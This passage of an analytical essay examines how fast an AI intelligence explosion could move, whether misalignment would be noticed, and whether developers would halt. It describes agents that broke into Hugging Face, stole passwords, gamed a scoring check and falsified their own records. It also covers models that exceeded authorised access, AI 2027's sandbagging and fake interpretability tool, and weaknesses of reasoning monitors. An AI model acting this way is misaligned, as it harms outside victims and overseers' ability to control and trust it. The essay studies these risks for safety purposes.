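If AI progressed at twice today's pace, the slowest of these responses, which takes 90 days, would span six months of progress at today's rate. That is roughly the time between one major model and its successor, so people could probably still recognise the system by the end. At ten times today's pace, 90 days would bring about two and a half years of progress. In the three years from 2023 to 2026, the best systems went from doing research tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take experts hours or days. A government that made its plan at the start of the 90 days would therefore be applying it to a very different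 system by the end.

The table assumes that the pace stays constant during the response, but in the model it keeps rising. With the figures that Chan and colleagues use, efficiency doubles in about two weeks once the pace has reached tenfold, and all the doublings from then on take only about 58 days in total. If a 90-day response began at that point, the equation would give an infinite value about a month before the response ended. Efficiency can't become infinite, so the equation must fail before then, and it can't be used to predict what the last month of the response would be like.

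AI could also speed up the human response by searching logs, comparing copies of a model and drafting orders. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues think AI might speed up both attackers and defenders, so that neither side falls behind. But a board or a cabinet still has to meet and be persuaded, and in a failed project the fastest help available may come from the system under suspicion.

### Better AI and power in the world

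Two and a half years of AI progress may make a system far better at research without an equal increase in what it can do to people, because it may still lack laboratories, factories or weapons. New materials need supply chains, and drugs and machines need tests that take time however clever the designer is.

Luuk's main objection to a fast takeoff, in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), is that a superintelligence could cause a quick catastrophe only if it already had the knowledge it needed or could get it quickly, and could also use that knowledge to gain control over the world. Luuk argues that a quick catastrophe is impossible if the missing knowledge has to come from physical experiments.

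Luuk supports the argument with a simulation in which an agent tests hypotheses that might lead to new capabilities. Intelligence affects which hypothesis the agent tests next, but not how long a test takes. If a share p of the hypotheses are useful, an agent with intelligence β picks a useful one with probability β + (1−β)p. A superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as an ordinary one with β = 0.1, however hard the problem. In the simulations it was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. Even an agent that always picked a useful hypothesis needed 902 units of time with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital tests that each took a hundredth of the time.

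The ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk set up the simulation. It measures intelligence on a scale that stops at 1, and it doesn't let a smarter agent design a shorter test or replace a test with a calculation, though good experimenters often do both. The floor set by the length of the tests is more convincing. If a vaccine trial takes six months because the immune system takes that long to respond, better reasoning will shorten the work around the trial much more than the trial itself.

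Luuk accepts that this floor is much weaker in purely digital domains, and AI research is mostly digital. The explosion could therefore go ahead while the AI's new physical technologies were still waiting to be tested. The floor also doesn't protect against what Luuk calls a "disaster waiting to happen", in which a system capable of catastrophe already exists and only a narrow authorisation barrier protects it.

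A misaligned AI might also pass the point of no return before it had much physical power. Copying itself to outside servers, as M3 did in the earlier example, requires no new physics. The need to run experiments would then delay the harm and give people longer to find the copies, but they would no longer be stopping a single project on machines they controlled.

### Human work and computing power as limits

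Some research tasks may remain too hard for AI. Suppose that a tenth of the work still needs people, at their normal speed, and that the rest can't proceed without it. Even if AI did the other nine tenths instantly, the company could work at most ten times as fast as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem. Cheaper AI labour helps less and less if the human share of the work stays the same, so the systems also have to become capable of tasks that only people could do before. An explosion would need the human share to shrink quickly, and Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will need people longest.

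A shortage of computing power is a more serious obstacle, because ideas in AI usually have to be tested on computers. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more machines, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. How much this would slow progress depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the supply of machines eventually limits progress.

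Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their resources across computing power and researchers between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies shifted towards it. On the simplest reading, they were substituting computing power for researchers, which gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

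But frontier models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to researchers' salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion on fixed hardware would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced, and in that case human researchers alone could have set one off.

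More efficient software doesn't remove this limit, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models by the same proportion. Better ways of predicting large-scale results from small experiments might remove it.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 observations, one per company and year, and the companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second result. The evidence doesn't settle whether a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion.

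Software progress could speed up greatly even if labour and computing power are poor substitutes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through one standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Under those assumptions, unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Progress could not keep accelerating without limit, but this maximum is three times the tenfold pace in the response-time table, and could still be too fast for any government to keep up with.

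### Training runs and the time each generation takes

In August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord objected in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the usual equations treat self-improvement as continuous, even though each round takes time. Ord calls this the generation time. It ranges from seconds for rewriting the software that gives a model tools and instructions, to months for a better main training run, to decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines.

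In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years.

If no doubling can take less than three months, the series reaches that limit after three doublings and stays there. Speed stays finite but still doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into that time, and if the gains add up without limit. If generation times have a floor, growth stays finite, however large each improvement is.

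(Readers who compare the papers should know that Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent in the growth equation, and not for λ divided by β. Both versions have their threshold at 1.)

Ord expects any intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI shortened each round of improvement, settle into steady but very fast exponential growth once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off when the systems neared some limit. The model behind the 17-month estimate would fit only the first phase. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speedup in research would give the world a decade of ordinary progress every year.

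Main training runs take months, which is the most obvious limit on how quickly each round of AI improvement can finish. Post-training only partly avoids this limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the rounds could keep getting shorter. That depends on developers using the efficiency gains to finish sooner rather than to train a larger model for just as long.

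Long training runs would give anyone trying to stop a failed project more time to respond to a warning, but might also mean fewer warnings. If each new generation takes at least three months, a two-week response will usually be complete before the next one exists. At a tenfold pace, though, each generation would be about two and a half years of progress ahead of the last. Ord points out that such large jumps take away the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

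It would also be hard to tell whether an explosion had begun. Ord shows that growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after can continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity, even though it looks like the start of a runaway process. No measurement over a limited period can show which is happening unless one already knows the shape of the curve. Waiting for proof would therefore use up the time available to respond.

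### The pace in late 2026

The most detailed evidence about the present pace comes from Anthropic. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked there between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, staff and computing power.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The "twice today's pace" column of the response-time table therefore roughly describes Anthropic already, if "today" means the period before late 2025. Across METR's range, Anthropic would make as much progress during a 90-day response as it would have made in four to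 nine months at the old rate.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations METR offers for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy to measure further progress well.

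METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. The company therefore has not yet reached full automation, the point from which the growth model measures time.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

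Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimated how much research labour would have to increase for the pace of AI progress to double (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

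So a tenfold increase in useful labour seems to have produced only a twofold increase in the pace. By the same reasoning, a tenfold increase in the pace would take at least a hundredfold increase in labour, unless computing power for experiments also grew. In the growth model's notation, Cotra's assumption corresponds to a λ of 0.5, compared with the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use. With a λ of 0.5, progress on fixed hardware would speed up only if β were also below 0.5, which is about half the value they use. Cotra chose the assumption for simplicity, but it shows how much the 17-month estimate depends on experiments not slowing the researchers down.

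Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy more machines for their experiments. If Anthropic did so in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This is consistent with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute can't explain the speed-up, because experiment compute is separate from training compute. But Tadepalli infers the extra machines from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing them. If the inference is right, the loop relies heavily on new hardware, which software improvements can't supply quickly.

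Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.) Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, set at twice the earlier rate. Cotra judges that the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already done so. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expects from future models.

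Forecast dates have moved earlier as a result. Mowshowitz puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Adding the growth model's 17 months would put a tenfold pace in the spring of 2029. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*. All these dates depend on the present acceleration continuing or compounding, which the evidence on computing power leaves in doubt.

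Researchers in the wider field were less sure even before these results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them on how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer was 41 to 60 per cent. Across this and two related questions, the median respondent did not expect such an acceleration but gave it a substantial chance. The survey does not reflect what has happened inside the companies since.

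Gradual progress is compatible with a fast takeoff. In 2022 Christiano expected AI systems to become more capable by degrees, without one great jump. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Both views can hold if progress speeds up. At ten times the pace, every intermediate system could still appear in order, but each stage that used to last a year would last about five weeks.

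## Whether anyone would notice the failure in time

The people in charge of an AI project will halt it only if they believe there is a reason to, and each day that passes before they see that reason leaves them less time to respond. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a misaligned system would show any sign of its fault before it was strong enough to overcome attempts to stop it.

### The treacherous turn

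In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered testing an AI by watching it in a closed environment and releasing it if it cooperates. A misaligned AI that understands its situation also has good reason to cooperate, because its developers would retrain it or switch it off if it revealed its goals. It would therefore behave well while it was weak, and even better as it became smarter. Once it was strong enough, it would strike without warning, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

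His scenario also explains why people would be off their guard. For years, every AI accident happens because the machine was too stupid, so engineers learn that smarter machines are safer. That lesson holds for as long as anyone can test it, but once AI is smart, "smarter is more dangerous".

A system could give no warning even if it hid nothing. If it wanted only to see people smile, it would honestly please them while that was the best method it knew. It would turn on them only when it found a better way to make them smile, and until then its developers would have no secret to discover.

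The counter-argument is that concealment is a difficult skill, which a system would have to learn while people were watching. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected a "sordid stumble", in which a system with bad values reveals them before it learns to hide them well. If this clumsy stage lasts for several models and several years, people will catch some of the failed attempts. But in an intelligence explosion, AI might get through it between one round of tests and the next.

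Overconfidence also makes a warning more likely. If many systems could try something, the first to try will probably be one that overrated its chances, and it will probably fail where people can see it. A system that knew about this bias could correct for it by waiting longer.

In 2015, the legal scholar Danaher compared Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism, which holds that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God because God's reasons may be beyond human understanding. Likewise, if an AI's plans may be beyond human understanding, its good behaviour is no evidence of good intentions. The comparison is uncomfortable for Bostrom because a theory that no observation could count against deserves suspicion.

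Good behaviour is still some evidence that a system is aligned, and the evidence is stronger when misalignment is harder for the system to hide. Suppose developers think there is a one in ten chance that a model is misaligned, and it passes a series of tests that an aligned model would always pass. If a misaligned model would fail four times out of five, passing lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If it would fail only one time in a hundred, passing lowers the chance only to 9.9 per cent.

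The two views imply different patterns of misbehaviour in the years before a takeoff. If systems stumble first, people should see and survive increasingly serious misbehaviour as models improve, along with poor attempts to hide it. If Bostrom is right, misbehaviour should become rarer as models get better at recognising tests, and what remains should occur mostly when a model detects no monitoring. But successful alignment would also produce a record of steadily better behaviour. A record in which misbehaviour grew for a while and then disappeared would be the hardest to interpret.

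### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test so far came from inside OpenAI. In the spring of 2026 the company was training a research model that it never meant to release, partly to make it more persistent and better at working with other agents. (An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools.)

On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note asking for the file in an internal system that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the system into a message board. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet during tasks in which OpenAI had forbidden it. Around that time, a team at the company noticed both the notes and the internet use.

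On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the shared system as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use took the shared system down. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it, so they rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that the agents had been communicating on a large scale, or what this meant. Testing resumed on 7 July.

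A new message board appeared the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with the research group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked. In ExploitGym, a model must break into a program through one specified flaw, and some of the tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained it,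 so they spent days looking for ways to mislead the check. OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and private data, and copied four private collections of code. Many noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. One refused to take part, while another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

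Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-based monitoring system with flagging it, and the company cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after they got in. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used an open-weight model running on the company's own machines, which helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and that it didn't know which model was responsible.

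OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received another alert because agents were now taking control of parts of its computing cluster. Responders began stopping the tests within six hours. On 20 July they found stolen passwords that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Another saved version from the same family ran until someone found it on 29 July.

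The response time depends on which sign counts as the first. The last column uses the tenfold pace that the growth model predicts some time after full automation.

| First sign | Days until OpenAI halted the model on 25 July | Progress in that time at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees the message board and the forbidden internet access | about 60 | about 20 months' worth |
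| 27 June: an alert leads staff to the message board | 28 | about 9 months' worth |
| 19 July: an alert sets off the full response | 6 | 2 months' worth |

Once OpenAI took the matter seriously, it acted fairly quickly. Most of the delay came before that, while different people each held part of the evidence. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

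OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the running notes in which a model reasons towards an answer. It used to monitor mainly agents that write code for staff, but now also covers the training and testing of frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to stop tests across all its systems and deciding who can order such a stop.

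OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote down their intentions openly, but such a monitor would be much less useful against a system that didn't write down its intentions.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three other organisations during tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given them access.

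That search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It called this misaligned behaviour but found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. As noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out, the assessment contradicts the company's July explanation. It also describes how the model's reasoning persuaded a monitor, and any monitor that reads a model's reasoning has this weakness.

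The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case on 4 August, and the finding about concealment doesn't cover it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

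### Failures that people saw and failures they could have missed

So far, 2026 looks more like a stumble than a treacherous turn. Agents that could break into a technology company also crashed the system they were using and discussed their plans in writing. Their misbehaviour had grown gradually. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run and found that the model had increasingly probed off-limits parts of its environment. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as common overall, but the more serious ones had increased sharply. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of other incidents that METR had documented across the major AI companies. People survived all of these incidents and could study them, which is how the hopeful view expects warnings to arrive.

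The record is weaker evidence about systems that try to hide. The agents at OpenAI tried to fool a scoring program, but METR found that they only rarely and weakly considered how to avoid detection by humans, so we don't know how well they would have hidden from people if they had tried harder.

The agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied. These were all small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled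 them.

A list of known failures also leaves out any that nobody found. If ten systems misbehave, nine of them clumsily and one with enough skill to escape every search, investigators will correctly report nine failures with no effective concealment, but they will miss the tenth. Anthropic's finding has the same limit. It covers four cases that a search found, and an earlier search had missed one of them even though the model wasn't hiding.

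Cotra, who took part in the METR investigation, was more pessimistic in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Six months earlier, the typical public case was a single agent cheating on a test. Cotra felt that this incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. Cotra thought that after another jump of the same size, agents might try to keep a group of copies running secretly on the company's machines, and that they would probably be able to do so within six months. Newer models could then join the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Cotra doubted that people would get another warning as clear, because later agents could cover their tracks better.

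One commenter answered that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and communicating or hiding information helped. The distinction matters for predicting such systems' goals, but it matters less for whether anyone would notice them, because an agent that hides information only to pass a test is still hiding it.

The months after a warning may be harder to interpret than the warning itself. OpenAI is now training its models against the behaviour it found. If similar incidents stop, the training may have worked, or the models may have learned which behaviour gets caught. The two would look much the same for a while, and during an intelligence explosion people would have little time to find out which had happened.

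### What outsiders can see

Companies use new systems internally first, so outsiders encounter the strongest ones late or not at all. Only a few OpenAI employees used the model that led the attack. It had no customers who could report problems, and it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. The public heard about the model because it attacked a target outside OpenAI. The agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own cluster. If they had attacked only that cluster, outsiders would have depended largely on the company to tell them.

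Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which measurements to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and hard to compare. The paper proposes standard reports to governments and auditors on how much of a company's research is done by AI and how fast algorithms are improving. The reports would also cover how the company decides to expand a system's internal use, how it oversees that system, and any incidents involving it.

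An invitation from the company can partly make up for the lack of rules. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them unredacted transcripts and let them return twice for more data. Most of the transcripts still lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and some appeared to break off early. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, before the agents took over parts of its own cluster. The agreement also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands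 by its conclusions.

To find out in early July whether OpenAI had a serious problem, a government would have had to ask the right team the right question. Even OpenAI's own incident leaders hadn't connected the separate pieces of evidence.

### From a signal to a reason to halt

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they watch for an attack, and they draw up lists of warning signs in advance. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to AI. It distinguishes an indicator, a kind of behaviour that would in theory point to a loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

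The seven indicators are scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned), manipulating people, deceiving them, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradually losing alignment during use. By February 2026 there were already indications of all seven, in experiments or in real use, so another example of any one is still a signal but no longer much cause for alarm. A scale accompanies the indicators to show how serious things have become.

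| Level | What people would observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
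| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

The report came out before the Hugging Face incident, which fits the scale badly. The incident began in a controlled test of a model with no real users, which matches level 1. But it also involved at least three of the indicators, as well as falsified records and a real victim, all of which belong to level 4. A scale that depends so much on whether a system is in real use will tend to underrate the internal systems that matter most in a takeoff.

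A real warning sign can still be too weak to act on. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and one run in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million runs, it will raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Because about 99 in 100 alarms will be false, the person on call will get used to dismissing them. For this reason, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats verification as a separate step between detection and response. But verification takes time, and he warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

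The strength of evidence needed to justify a halt depends on what the halt would cost and what loss it could prevent. If a halt costs C and prevents a loss of L when the fault is real, it is worth ordering once the probability of a real fault exceeds C/L. For a test run that costs $10,000 to interrupt and could do $10 million of damage, the threshold is one in a thousand. If withdrawing a company's best system costs $5 billion and could prevent a loss of $100 billion, the threshold is 5 per cent. When the possible loss is human extinction, the formula can justify a halt on almost any evidence. People who already fear that outcome will want to act on signals that others regard as noise.

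Evidence also persuades people for reasons that have little to do with its strength. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging Face hack was new, and asks why it made such an impression. A named victim and a public disclosure probably helped. A company that found the first signs of a failed project in its own logs would have neither.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert, a link to a particular test, and agents communicating in a way nobody had authorised. This evidence would hardly have justified withdrawing the company's leading products, but it was enough to justify stopping one test, which would have caused very little disruption.

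## Whether the developer would stop its own project

Halting a company's leading system would cost far more than stopping one test. The company would have to be willing to give the order and have enough control over its computers, models and work to carry it out. Its board may refuse to order a shutdown while one is still possible, or wait until it is too late.

### The pressures against a halt

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026), former US Treasury official Connor Martin compares the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

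A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used rough numbers to illustrate a company's choice about whether to stop. Suppose the company thinks the transition has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds AGI first, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing, even though the company sees a one in five chance of disaster if it continues.

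On the same numbers, a short halt is worthwhile if a repair would raise the company's own figure to 90 per cent and the rival has less than a one in three chance of overtaking in the meantime. If the company learns that its system is probably misaligned, its own figure may fall below the rival's 60 per cent, and it should then stop even if the rival is certain to overtake. But rivals use similar methods, so the discovery should also lower the company's opinion of their systems. If the two figures fall to 40 and 30 per cent, carrying on still looks better than stopping. Each company can also believe that it is more careful than all its rivals, though at most one of them can be right.

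Halting a project loses a developer more of its lead in a fast takeoff, because its rivals progress faster while it is stopped. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, measured at today's pace of progress. A one-week halt would shorten that lead by one week if the rival works at today's pace, and by ten weeks if the rival is ten times as fast. At the faster pace, a nine-day halt would use up the whole lead. A developer that automated its research long before anyone else would lose little by stopping, because its rivals would still be slow. Developers that automate at about the same time would lose much more. They can, however, investigate a suspect system while it keeps working without losing any of their lead, so executives will be tempted to do that instead of halting.

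Financial pressure also discourages stopping. In September, Martin noted that both companies were preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks had fallen after several chief executives called for a slowdown. However, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced a six-week delay. The delay may not have caused the rise, and shareholders would probably react differently if the company withdrew the model that earned its revenue.

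Executives can estimate what they would lose by halting the project, but they cannot be certain that the system is faulty, and some of their own researchers will dispute that it is. They may also hope that the next version will fix the fault, as often happens with ordinary software. This is riskier in a failed AGI project, because the faulty system does much of the work on the next version.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. One misaligned system wouldn't meet that condition, because the company could still expect its next attempt to succeed.

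Amodei also argues that staying in front helps safety. He wants Anthropic to set an example that recruits and customers will push other companies to copy, and he thinks the leading company can do this better, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can also set an example from second place, and that by racing towards superintelligence Anthropic induces others to do the same.

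OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their safety policies to account for competition. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay deployment when a model's abilities outgrew the company's safeguards. Firstpost reports that it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. A company without a binding commitment can still stop, but someone has to persuade it to do so while a rival is close behind.

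### The vote in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* follows one such argument from the first suspicions to the consequences. It shows how the pressures could combine, but it is not evidence of how a real company would decide, because it is fiction and its writers chose the outcome.

In September 2027, an American company called OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4 working on AI research. They make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than follow the company's rules.

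An older model, Agent-3, finds the first clue. Copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment research after Agent-3 adds random noise to them, as though Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover, some of it during unrelated tasks. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the company's leaders hesitate because each finding could have an innocent explanation and DeepCent is close behind.

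In October, someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. Worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it further could lead to a takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at almost full speed.

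The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs without correcting the fault, and Agent-4 becomes more cautious. By November it has produced Agent-5, which understands what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee rewards it with more autonomy. In December people could probably still shut it down if they tried, but those in charge see no reason to. In mid-2030 a successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

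In the other ending, two members vote the other way and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but locks the memory its copies share so that they have to write to one another in English, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies can't agree on a story, so they tell contradictory lies, which finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

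The replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can catch it plotting because they can follow its reasoning. By January 2028, the researchers have used it to develop an aligned successor. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay, then slowly regains it with computing power that the President transfers from its American rivals.

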